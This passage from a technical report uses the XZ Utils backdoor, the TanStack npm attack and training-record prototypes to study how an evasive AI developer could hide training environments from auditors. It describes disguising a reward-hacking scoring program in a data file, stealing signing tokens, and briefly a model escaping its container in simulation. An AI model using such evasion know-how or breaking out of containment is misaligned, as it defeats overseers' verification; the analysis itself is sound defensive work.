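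Google's system allows exceptions. Services that do not handle sensitive data may have looser policies or none. In an emergency, an employee can override the check by giving a reason, but the system then saves a reference to a snapshot of the code and alerts the service's owners and Google's central security team. A separate process checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that break the current policy.

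Google also makes an exception for some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", where it says human code review before deployment is unsuitable. It uses alternative controls for this work but does not describe them. Researchers who change a training run several times a day could find it impractical to wait for approval each time. A check that only recorded the environments, without requiring prior human review, would slow them down less.

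Binary Authorization makes it harder for one employee to act alone, although two who collude could approve each other's changes. Google gives no figures for how many attacks or mistakes the check has stopped, so the argument for it relies on its design and Google's continued use of it across its services.

The company's control over the policy matters more when the developer is evasive. Changing the policy takes a code change and a review, both inside Google. If Google wanted to run an unrecorded program, it could approve an exception, and Borg would start the program.

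Other cluster managers also leave this choice to whoever runs them. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, does not check by default how a program was built or who signed it. Block, a financial technology company, had to add a component that verifies signatures and attestations before its clusters accept a program. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar check for Kubernetes customers, intended partly to stop insiders from bypassing a company's normal testing. These tools help a cluster's owner enforce its own rules on its staff, but they are not meant to hold the owner to anyone else's rules.

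### A proposed gate for AI models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes applying the same idea to AI models. Companies often download a trained model from a public collection and train it further for their own purposes. Under the proposal, an automatic gate would inspect each model, dataset or software package before it enters a company's training or deployment systems, then allow it, block it or quarantine it for a person to examine.

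A model would come with signed claims about its training, covering the datasets and how the developer sampled from them, the training code, software libraries, main training settings, hardware, and the run's logs and output digests. Each claim would be an in-toto attestation tied to the model's digest. A second set of claims would cover the released files, including whether they contain executable code and what a security scan found.

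The list of training claims has no entry for reinforcement-learning environments. It does include an "environment snapshot", but that describes the training host's containers and library versions. As with TAIBOM, a developer could list the calendar task as data and its test script as code. The entry for sampling policies might also show whether the training relied mainly on short coding tasks or on day-long browser assignments.

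In the paper's one worked case, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and whose file format can run hidden code when opened. The gate applies its file-format rules, scans the contents, quarantines the model and lists what the supplier would have to fix. If the team also opens the model in a sandbox and sees it try to contact an outside server, for example, the gate can block it instead of quarantining it.

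The case is hypothetical, since Tan and colleagues report a design for the gate but no working version or measurements. They plan to test it against a compromised software package, a set of malicious models and models with hidden backdoors, and to measure how much it slows a company's work. One planned measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. This could overstate the gate's success because a rule can be triggered without stopping the attack.

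The design is also more lenient than the browser's rule. Tan and colleagues do not assume that every model will have reliable signed provenance, so the gate falls back on scanning and quarantine when it is missing. This is sensible for a company that wants to use public models today, but a supplier that leaves out the training record may still be approved. They also do not claim that the gate would stop every attacker who adapts to it, and acknowledge that static scans cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

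### Who could refuse an unrecorded training run?

A similar rule for training environments would need a party outside the developer's control that can withhold something the developer needs, such as computing power, access to environments or a place to run the finished model.

| Party | What it could refuse | How an evasive developer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | To start a training run without a logged environment inventory | Train on its own machines, or describe the run as some other kind of work |
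| Operator of the cluster scheduler | To let a run load an environment whose digest is not in the inventory | Operate the scheduler itself and change the policy |
| Outside company deploying the model | To load a checkpoint without a logged training record | Deploy the model itself, or file a record that leaves out 50 environments |

The last row shows why refusing unlogged checkpoints would be weaker than refusing unlogged certificates. A browser relies on the domain name and key in a certificate, and the log entry contains both. A company that deploys a model relies on its weights, but the log would contain only the developer's account of how it produced them. Rejecting every checkpoint without a record forces the developer to file one. If the developer lists only 850 of its 900 environments, the deployer would still see a valid signature and inclusion proof.

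Refusal would do more to make the log complete if it happened when the training software tried to load an environment. An independent scheduler could give the run access only to tasks in the log and block other network connections. The developer would then have to log all 900 environments or bring in the remaining 50 some other way, perhaps by hiding them in the training code. A cloud provider is the most obvious candidate to operate the scheduler, since it already controls the machines, but it would need a reason to do so. Google stopped trusting Symantec's certificates partly to protect Chrome's users, whereas a cloud provider that turned away a large AI developer would lose a customer and might gain nothing. A law could give providers a reason by making them liable for running unrecorded training.

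A developer that owns its cluster and deploys its own model may not face any of these parties. Its own staff operate the scheduler and set the policy. Its customers query the model over the internet and never receive the checkpoint, so they cannot check its digest against a log. They could demand a training record before buying, but they would have to trust the developer's claim that the recorded checkpoint was the one answering them. A developer that uses the model only internally has no customers to demand a record.

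Trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement of what code they are running, could give outsiders better evidence of what happened on the developer's machines. A regulator could then require that evidence before allowing a model to be sold. The regulator would still need a way to detect training on machines that produced no evidence and to stop the developer from using the resulting model in-house.

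## XZ Utils, 2024: malicious code from an authorised maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing files. Two official releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into servers that used them. The person behind it was a maintainer with authority to accept changes, publish releases and sign them, whereas the attackers at SolarWinds and DigiNotar broke in from outside. The XZ Utils case is probably the closest well-documented software parallel to an evasive developer, because the releases had genuine signatures and correct digests.

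### Two years of useful work

According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. Lasse Collin had maintained it as an unpaid hobby, largely alone, for over a decade. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More followed, and these early patches seem fine even in retrospect, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

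In spring 2022, two other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of that year and was publishing releases by March 2023.

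A background check on Jia Tan would have found a lot of good work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's history and found that most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations. Only eight commits (recorded changes to the code) were malicious, all in 2024.

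### Where the backdoor was

Anyone could read the project's source in its public repository on GitHub. For each release, the maintainer also made an archive by hand, and many Linux distributions built their packages from that archive instead of from the repository. Jia Tan divided the backdoor between the two:

| Material | In the public repository | In the release archive | What it looked like |
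|---|---|---|---|
| Two compressed files containing the malicious program and the scripts to install it | Yes | Yes | Sample files for testing the decompressor |
| An altered script, `build-to-host.m4`, that unpacked those files during a build | No | Yes | A standard helper script |

Disguising the malicious code as test files suited the project, because a compression library needs damaged and unusual files to test itself on. According to a note written in the repository long before Jia Tan arrived, many of these files had been made by hand and had "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". The engineer who discovered the backdoor noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two new files (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The altered script did not stand out, because maintainers routinely add such scripts when they prepare an archive.

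The script acted only when, among other conditions, it was running on an ordinary 64-bit Linux machine and someone was building a package in Debian or RPM format, the two main formats for Linux. An investigator who compiled the archive without building a package would have got a clean library. When a distribution built its package, the script put the malicious program into the library. Several distributions load that library into OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, so whoever held one particular private key could run commands on those servers without logging in.

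### The component list and the digest

An SBOM for an affected server would have correctly listed XZ Utils 5.6.0 or 5.6.1. The backdoor was part of that component, which everyone expected to be there, so it had no name or version of its own to list.

A component hash would also have matched the malicious archive. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) shows the recipe that NixOS, a Linux distribution, used to build version 5.6.0. The recipe gave the address of Jia Tan's archive and its SHA-256 digest, so the build would have accepted only the malicious archive. NixOS distributed the malicious version to users, but the backdoor was inactive there because it targeted Debian and Fedora.

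An SBOM that met CISA's 2026 minimum could also have omitted Jia Tan's two files, because they were presented as test data, not code. An inventory of training environments that allowed the same omission could miss a second scoring program hidden in a data file.

As with Log4j, SBOMs that included indirect dependencies would have helped people find the affected machines after the disclosure. OpenSSH itself does not use XZ's library, but the distributions modify it to load a library from systemd, which starts and stops services on Linux, and that library loads XZ's. Pre-release versions of Red Hat's Fedora distribution had included the backdoor, so the company treated all its machines running those versions as tainted and had them reinstalled or rebuilt.

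### A signer entitled to sign

Jia Tan signed the release archives. GitHub also generates an archive of each release from the public repository, without the developer's signature, and that archive lacked the altered script. A distribution that insisted on the developer's signature would have taken the archive with the working backdoor and rejected the harmless one. Debian came close to insisting on it. A message in the April 2024 discussion *New supply-chain security tool* describes Debian's preferred form of source as a release archive signed by the original project. On Fedora's developer list, Chris Adams pointed out that signed sources don't help when the signer is the problem.

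Jia Tan's authority as an XZ maintainer also helped get a request approved outside the project. Google runs a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. In July 2023, Jia Tan asked for OSS-Fuzz to test XZ with one feature turned off, a feature that the backdoor would later use to take over functions in OpenSSH. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program at Google correctly found that the request came from a listed contact with a history of contributions to XZ, and labelled it ready to merge. A person then quickly approved it.

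A public log of signatures would have done little on its own, because it would have shown a known maintainer, Jia Tan, signing a release as the job required. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, however, argues that such logs make hidden backdoors significantly harder to activate. Lins and colleagues propose a stronger log entry that ties each release's digest to an exact version of the source, so that others can rebuild the release and compare it with the published one.

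### Would SLSA have stopped it?

Provenance checks would arguably have blocked the malicious release, because the altered script was missing from the public repository. If Debian and Fedora had required provenance showing that a trusted build service had made each XZ archive from that repository, they would have rejected the archive Jia Tan made by hand, which would have had no such provenance. SLSA makes the same argument about an attack on Webmin, a server administration tool, in which the attacker made the build system use source files that differed from the public ones. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* applies it to event-stream, a JavaScript package, where an attacker published a malicious version without a corresponding change to the source.

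Such a rule would have rejected many legitimate projects too. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the source archive that the hosting platform generates automatically, and they could not establish exactly where the code for 9 of the packages came from. If Debian had generated provenance for its own build of XZ, the record would have listed Jia Tan's archive by its correct digest, and a verifier would have had no reason to reject the build.

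Jia Tan, who had enough control as a maintainer, could also have adapted by adding the altered script to the public repository, which already contained the malicious program, or to the official build instructions. A trusted build service would then have produced the backdoored archive with valid provenance. A preview of an earlier draft of SLSA's threat list named "the libxz attack" as an example of a malicious producer, a threat against which SLSA offers no direct protection. The current working draft, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, uses an unnamed producer as its example instead.

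To a distribution, Jia Tan was the producer, with authority to release XZ, but to Collin, who was still a maintainer and acting honestly, Jia Tan was a rogue insider. The Source Track's two-person review is meant to stop such insiders, but it would have required Collin to review two binary files that nobody could read. Under SLSA, review systems should make such changes understandable, for example by displaying an image instead of its raw bytes, but SLSA provides no way to catch a change that merely looks harmless. Another change, made in late February 2024, gives some evidence of how such a review might have gone. Jia Tan disabled a security feature in XZ with a subtle typing error in a piece of test code, and the repository names Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, though Jia Tan may have forged the name.

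Enforced provenance would probably have stopped the attack in the form it took, but not an attacker willing to put the script in the repository. Forcing the attacker to do that would still have helped, because more people could have seen the script before the release. This benefit depends on the source being public and on somebody reading it.

### Building the library twice

A reproducible build would have exposed the backdoor only if it started from uncompromised source code. Lins and colleagues point out that two honest builders working from a compromised archive would produce the same backdoored library, and the match would falsely reassure them.

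Malka therefore built XZ from both the maintainer's archive and GitHub's copy of the public source, and compared the finished libraries. They were identical for a clean version. They were also identical for the malicious version 5.6.1, because NixOS does not meet the conditions that the backdoor checks for. Malka then set `RPM_ARCH`, a variable that the script looks for as a sign that someone is building an RPM package, and the libraries differed. The one from Jia Tan's archive was 258 kilobytes and the other 210, and the larger one contained `_get_cpuid`, a function that analysts had already traced to the backdoor.

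The method works, but Malka already knew which variable to set. A distribution that ran the comparison routinely would have caught the backdoor only if its builds met the attacker's conditions, as Debian's and Fedora's did. The method also requires software that builds identically every time. XZ built identically in all 17 versions of the NixOS package collection that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023, but one or two other basic packages did not in 12 of those versions.

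The archive can also be compared directly with the repository, without building anything, but this check would need a list of exceptions, because legitimate archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, according to *XZ backdoor brainstorming* from openSUSE, another distribution. One openSUSE engineer added that the XZ backdoor had been switched on in this kind of file. PostgreSQL, a database project, has gone further and made its archives reproducible, so anyone can confirm that an archive came from the public source. However, this approach relies on a project's own maintainers to do the work, and a dishonest maintainer has no reason to do it.

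### Half a second

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident (The Intercept, 2024). He noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time on machines running a pre-release version of Debian, and he had seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. A failed login took 0.299 seconds with the old version of XZ's library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. He first suspected a fault in Debian's package, then traced the delay to XZ's library and from there to the release archives. He posted his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0.

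Freund traced the delay to the part of the backdoor that searched memory for the functions it was meant to replace. A better-written backdoor might have caused a delay too short for anyone to notice. Ordinary testing probably wouldn't have revealed what the backdoor did either, because it accepted commands only from the holder of one private key and stayed inactive under some debugging tools. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* suggests running software in a sandbox to catch attacks of this kind, but the sandbox would have had to resemble a real Debian or Fedora system closely enough to pass the backdoor's checks.

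Users of Red Hat's distributions had already seen the Valgrind errors on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a purported fix that was only a distraction, then replaced the two "test files" with versions that no longer caused the errors. The message with the new files looked like good record-keeping: "To better reproduce these files in the future, a constant seed was used." People accepted the explanation because it came from the maintainer.

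The project's records became very useful after Freund raised the alarm. The repository showed which account had added the two files and when. Collin reviewed almost three years of Jia Tan's changes, and Przymus and Durieux report that the review confirmed the eight malicious commits. GitHub had meanwhile disabled the repository, which broke the links in Freund's post, so Patrakov (2024) posted replacement links to a copy on another site. A verifier of training records would also want copies that neither the developer nor its hosting company can take down.

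### A correct digest on a disguised task

The same trick would work with the calendar task. Suppose its archive includes `dates.bin`, which the documentation describes as sample calendar data. On an auditor's computer, the test script runs the library's tests and writes 1 if February 2100 has twenty-eight days. On the developer's training host, which the script recognises by a setting, it unpacks a second scoring program from `dates.bin` and uses it to reward reading files outside the container. The archive is identical in both places, so its digest is too. The developer can list the archive, sign the list and publish the signature in a transparency log without making a false entry.

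Here the record is complete and bound to the right files, but a reader who relies on the description, or on a trial run in the wrong conditions, will misjudge what the developer rewarded. An auditor would do better to run the task on a copy of the training host, with the developer's real settings. A commenter at LWN, a Linux news site, suggests another check, which involves asking where each test file came from, getting the instructions for making it, and seeing whether they produce the same file. The commenter adds that overworked maintainers find this kind of vetting hard. It would be harder still for an auditor with half a million tasks, and some files have no instructions to repeat. If a language model does the grading, no reviewer can read its billions of weights, so the auditor would have to study how it grades.

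Freund and the people who helped him had the library, its source and an older version to compare it with, which an outside verifier of AI training would usually lack. By the time of Freund's first post, another engineer had extracted the malicious code and a third had written a script to detect vulnerable machines. An AI company's environments are usually secret, and its customers may never receive the model's weights. Customers might notice that a new model behaves oddly, but it will also differ from the previous one in many intended ways, and they could not trace the oddity to `dates.bin`. Lins and colleagues report that many experts who analysed the XZ case believe similar attacks are possible in closed-source software, where fewer people can investigate.

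A regulator would know whom to question or fine, because an AI developer is a registered company with employees who can testify about who wrote the second scoring program. XZ's users did not have this advantage, because "Jia Tan" was presumably a pseudonym.

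## TanStack, 2026: malicious packages with valid attestations

Provenance checks would probably have blocked Jia Tan's hand-made XZ archive, because no trusted build service had produced it. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious TanStack packages that would have passed the same checks. TanStack is an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites the security firm Socket's estimate that one of these libraries gets more than 12 million downloads a week.

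Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages appeared on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. They carried validly signed provenance that named TanStack's real repository and release process, and the build service it always used.

### From a proposed change to a release

TanStack builds its packages on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts, called workflows, on GitHub's machines. TanStack's release workflow uses trusted publishing, which avoids storing a long-lived npm password that could be stolen. Instead, GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that proves its identity, and npm accepts packages from whoever presents that token.

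Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote a postmortem on the day of the attack, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. Together with SLSA's account, it gives this sequence:

1. An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code. A workflow that measures the size of the libraries built the proposed code automatically, with access meant for the project's own code.
2. That build put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded components that workflows share to save time. The outsider then emptied the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.
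3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated and legitimate changes. Each merge started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files. Malicious code in them took the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

Nobody had stolen an npm password, and the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), notes that the attacker had not modified the release workflow either. TanStack concluded that the attack needed all three weaknesses. TanStack had never audited the type of workflow that let the outsider in, although security researchers had long known it was dangerous.

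The packages stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. They also acted as a worm, finding other packages that each victim maintained and publishing infected versions of them. The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral AI. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) links the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the campaign began on 29 April with other targets.

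The TanStack packages affected companies including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers got into its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### What the provenance said

Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, published the provenance of one malicious package. Every entry in the second column below was true.

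| Field | Entry | What a reader could not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | TanStack's own | Files from outside the repository had entered through the cache |
| Workflow | The release workflow, on the main branch | The workflow's publishing step never ran |
| Build service | GitHub's hosted machines | Malicious code was running on the machine |
| Run | The number of the run | The run ended in failure |

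To get such a record signed, software inside the build sends the identity token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for ten minutes. The software signs the record with a temporary key, adds the signed record to a public transparency log and deletes the key.

npm then makes its own checks. According to GitHub's *Details on npm provenance*, it confirms that the build ran on a cloud-hosted machine from a public repository, and that the package's name, version and digest match the signed statement. It also compares the statement with the certificate, because code running in the build can falsify the statement but not the details that Sigstore puts in the certificate.

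The attackers were inside a real run of TanStack's release workflow, so an accurate description of that run gave their packages the right credentials, and they did not need to falsify anything. npm's checks all compare one part of the record with another, so they could not establish whether TanStack had written the code that was using the token. Kurmi concludes that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline was working as intended.

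### Was it level 2 or level 3?

Kurmi, of the security firm StepSecurity, also wrote that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine repeated the claim. If it were true, the attack would have defeated SLSA's highest current build level.

The claim that the packages had level 3 provenance is wrong. Their signatures were valid, but SLSA points out that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, so its statement after the attack might not settle the matter. However, SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) gave the feature the same rating when npm introduced it, three years before the attack. GitHub also tells users that attestations made on its hosted machines reach level 2 by default and that level 3 takes an additional step.

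The attack is further evidence that the build platform did not meet SLSA level 3, which requires a platform to stop builds from tampering with each other and from reaching the signing identity. The TanStack attackers tampered with another build and reached the signing identity. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, slides for a talk at the software security organisation's conference in Vienna, suggests testing whether attackers who completely control a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. The TanStack attackers were able to do so on 11 May.

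The confusion is understandable because SLSA provenance does not include its own level. A level 2 record and a level 3 record can have the same fields, and both signatures will verify, so readers have to find out separately how the build service works. Signed environment inventories would have the same problem, because a record that the training job signed for itself might look exactly like one from an isolated signer.

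### What isolation would and would not have prevented

SLSA describes the level 2 customer as trusting every developer who can influence the build. At level 3, the customer trusts the platform instead. For example, the level 3 builder that SLSA announced for npm packages in 2023 builds the package, writes the provenance and signs it in separate jobs, each on its own virtual machine. Malicious code in the build job can still damage the package, but it cannot reach the identity used to sign the provenance.

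SLSA argues that a level 3 platform would have stopped the TanStack attack at the cache. That seems right for the attack as it happened, though the outsider's code would still have run. SLSA doesn't cover workflows that give outsiders' code too much access, and attackers could use such a workflow to steal publishing credentials instead. The stolen credentials would not give them level 3 provenance, so a customer who required it could still refuse their packages.

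Isolation would also not help if the malicious code reached the build by an approved route, such as an infected library that TanStack had chosen to use. The platform would then build the malicious package in isolation, keep its signing key safe and sign an accurate record of the build. A customer who checked that each package came from the expected repository and build service would still accept it, as they would have accepted the packages of 11 May.

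With the isolated signer, "the trust root moves rather than disappears", as SLSA puts it. On GitHub, a project reaches level 3 by handing part of its build to a shared workflow that its own developers did not write. Whoever controls that workflow could then falsify records for every project that uses it.

### Two failed runs

The malicious files broke TanStack's tests. The release workflow was designed to publish only after the tests passed, so in both runs it skipped its publishing step and ended in failure. But the packages were already on npm:

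| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages reach npm | 19:20:39 | 19:26:14 |
| Run ends with status "failure" | 19:20:47 | 19:26:20 |

Within eight seconds of the first publication, npm had new packages from a run that, according to GitHub, had failed before publishing anything, but nobody was comparing the two records. SLSA notes that the standard tools for checking provenance do not check whether the run succeeded, and estimates that an alert for this kind of mismatch would have revealed the attack within minutes.

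Outsiders noticed the malicious packages before TanStack did. In its summary, TanStack says that a researcher, Kurmi, detected them within 20 minutes, but its timeline lists a different researcher's post at about 19:50 as the first public report, 24 to 29 minutes after the two batches appeared. Kurmi credits StepSecurity's automated package scanner with the detection. The malicious packages were clearly different from the clean ones. One clean version had 101 files and a 190-kilobyte archive, while a malicious version of the same package had 124 files and a 905-kilobyte archive, though both had the same trusted publisher.

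TanStack had no alerts of its own for its package releases. It acknowledged the report about ten minutes later but could not withdraw the packages itself, because npm does not let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove them, and malicious versions remained installable for hours.

TanStack admits that it was lucky. In the text that traeai reproduces, it says that an attacker who took care not to break the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The runs would then have succeeded, and an alert for failed runs would not have fired. As in the XZ case, where Freund noticed a half-second delay, people caught the attack early partly because the attackers had made a mistake.

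A second build would have been a more dependable check. TanStack's public source was clean, so an independent party building from it on separate machines would not have loaded the altered cache. If TanStack's builds are reproducible, comparing the two packages would have revealed the tampering. Debian's builders started from Jia Tan's compromised XZ archive, so a second build from the same archive would have been compromised too.

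### Changes at npm and GitHub

GitHub runs both npm and GitHub Actions, and in the months around the attack it changed several defaults that the attackers had relied on. Since June 2026, less trusted workflows cannot alter the cache that release workflows use, and GitHub's standard tool for fetching code does not fetch outsiders' code in the riskiest kinds of workflow unless the project overrides this default. By default, version 12 of npm's installation program stops packages from running scripts during installation. Since July, GitHub's automatic updater has waited three days before proposing a new version of a package, to give people time to find malicious versions. Security fixes are exempt from the delay.

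The most relevant change for record-keeping is staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May. For projects that opt in, npm holds each package from an automated workflow until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. The attackers could then have used the stolen token to submit the 84 versions, but not to release them. Staged publishing would provide little protection, however, if the maintainer approved everything without looking.

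TanStack removed the unsafe workflow, emptied its caches and tightened its publishing controls, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported on 28 August that the same campaign had published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another compromised package that also had valid provenance.

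### Who signs the training record?

An AI developer could easily repeat TanStack's mistake by having its training software write and sign the environment inventory from inside the training run. The calendar task's test script runs on the developer's machines during training, and so do the model's own commands. If the script can access the signing token, a malicious vendor could hide code in the script that steals the token and signs an inventory that omits the calendar task. A model might be able to do the same if it broke out of its container, as the model Anthropic deliberately trained badly did in simulation.

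Shared storage would be a risk too. A training cluster might keep copies of popular tasks so that runs don't have to download them each time. A rogue researcher could use a small experiment to replace the stored calendar task, and a production run would later load the altered copy. If the inventory took its digests from the run's configuration file, it would still list the approved version. The recording software should therefore compute each digest from the files the run loads, and do so on a machine that neither the environments nor the researchers can reach.

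These precautions protect an honest company. Against an evasive developer, it matters who operates the signer:

| Who signs the inventory | Could a rogue researcher or vendor falsify it? | Could the developer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The training job | Yes, with code inside the run | Yes |
| A separate, isolated service that the developer runs | Not from inside the run | Yes, because it controls the service and the key |
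| An outside party that observes the run itself | Not from inside the run | Only by deceiving the observer or training elsewhere |

A developer in the second row might pass OWASP's test against every employee and still have its signing service omit 50 of its 900 environments. An auditor who examined the service's isolation would find nothing wrong with it.

GitHub held the logs of the failed runs, npm held the publication times, and anyone could download the packages and count the files. Researchers could therefore reconstruct what had happened without TanStack's permission, although TanStack welcomed the help. By contrast, an AI developer that owns its cluster, signing service and checkpoint store holds all the equivalent evidence and can delete it.

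An outside signer is therefore necessary, and prototypes such as AIBoMGen are attempts to build the recording into an independent platform. An outside signature is not enough by itself, though. Sigstore was independent of TanStack, and Sigstore's keys were never compromised, but it could not observe the build and issued a certificate to whoever held the right token. Likewise, an outside firm that signed whatever inventory an AI developer sent it would sign the list of 850.

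## AIBoMGen and Atlas: two prototypes that record AI training

Two research prototypes are designed to record AI training without relying on the developer's account. *AIBoMGen*, from Ghent University and the Belgian research centre imec, runs the whole job on a platform that the developer does not control. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) instead uses processors that can sign a statement of what code they are running. Both prototypes record the training of small models, and neither project reports a reinforcement-learning run. An evasive developer could also break the assumptions behind each.

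### A platform that runs the job

AIBoMGen's users cannot log in to the machine that trains their model. They send files and settings through a narrow web interface, and the platform does the rest:

1. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data.
2. A scheduler gives the job to a worker machine, which downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated container, using the platform's own training code.
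3. The worker records the settings, the container image and the computing resources that the job uses.
4. When training ends, the worker computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, including the finished model, and lists them in a signed in-toto link.
5. It then writes an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format, signs it with the platform's key, and puts everything in storage that only the platform can change.

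Someone who later receives the model can upload it with the link, and the platform compares the digests. Another check rehashes every stored file. The verifier has to trust the platform but not the engineer's account of which dataset was used for training.

The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. To use it, a leading AI company would have to give its weights and environments to an outside operator with a cluster large enough for the training. The current version is a proof of concept and is not intended for production.

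Because the platform records every job, a developer cannot quietly omit one of the job's input files from the list. As under SLSA, the developer can still hide earlier training in the starting checkpoint, because the AIBOM would contain that checkpoint's digest but nothing about how the developer made it. *AIBoMGen* leaves linking successive records into a full history to future work.

The paper's abstract claims that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. Comparing digests should reveal a changed file, but the paper supports the claim by reasoning through types of attack and reports no tampering tests. It also acknowledges that a model file can contain hidden code, that a job might escape from its container, and that an attacker might find a flaw in the web interface or steal the signing key. A poisoned dataset in a valid format would get a correct digest and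 pass every check.

### What it costs to make a record

The Ghent researchers timed the platform on one computer with an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. Averages for three of their five settings were:

| Passes through the data | Training | Making the record | Record as a share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 3.0% |
| 25 | 58.5 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 0.7% |
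| 100 | 230.8 seconds | 0.38 seconds | 0.2% |

Creating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds in all five settings. The time hardly changed because the platform hashes the files once, however long the training lasts. Larger files would take longer, and the files in these tests were small.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured hashing on larger models. Ordinary signing software hashes a file sequentially on a CPU. This took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupied 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. At that speed, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

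Their remedy is to split the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hash the blocks in parallel on a GPU, and combine the results in a Merkle tree like the one in a transparency log. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. Hashing therefore looks practical even for very large checkpoints, and a coding task is far smaller. The tree gives a different digest from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the producer and the verifier have to agree on the method.

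Sentry also uses a second kind of hash, the lattice hash, which would suit a list of environments. Training software shuffles its tasks, and the total of a lattice hash does not depend on the order in which the software loads them:

total = h(E1) + h(E2) + … + h(E900)

Each h(E) is a digest split into 16-bit numbers, and the addition works on each number separately, starting again from zero when a sum reaches 65,536. A recorder could add one digest whenever the training software loads an environment. If the developer then listed only 850 environments, the verifier would add up 850 digests and get a different total from the recorder's.

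The recorder could add the calendar task's digest on every attempt, which would let a verifier check how often the model tried it. It would then have to hash an attempt number along with the task, because adding the same digest 65,536 times returns the total to its starting value. Gan and Ghodsi assume that signers are honest, but a developer who writes its own environments could search for files whose digests add up to a total it wants. The digests would need to be long enough to make that search infeasible.

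### Approved jobs and arbitrary code

AIBoMGen achieves its guarantees by not running its users' own code. It accepts only approved jobs that use the machine-learning library TensorFlow to train a model to classify tabular data or images, or to predict a number from them. The platform's operators must examine and add any other library or custom script before it can be used. *AIBoMGen* justifies this restriction by arguing that users' code running on the worker could bypass the recording, falsify the AIBOM or alter the files.

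The restriction is tolerable for image classification because a folder of labelled photographs contains no programs. But the calendar task's container recipe and test script are both programs, and so are the commands that the model writes during training as it searches for the bug. Nobody can approve those commands before training starts because they don't exist yet.

Approving the rest by hand would be slow. At ten minutes each, half a million test scripts would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for more than 40 people. The XZ backdoor showed that a reviewer can also approve a file without understanding what it does.

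A more promising design would separate environment code from the code that can access the weights. The platform would run an approved training program on its GPUs and put each environment on a separate, sealed machine, with only text and scores passing between them. It would hash each environment's archive before starting the environment. The malicious code in TanStack's build reached the signing key, but under this design a test script could not, whatever it contained.

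This design has its own drawbacks. As with a hermetic build, environments that vendors host themselves would have to move inside, and the seal would have to withstand a model that tried to break out. Every change a researcher made to the training program would still need approval. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* argues that competition and the experimental nature of the work give even honest developers reasons to under-report unplanned changes. A slow approval process would add another reason, since researchers could avoid the wait by training somewhere else.

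### Letting the processor sign

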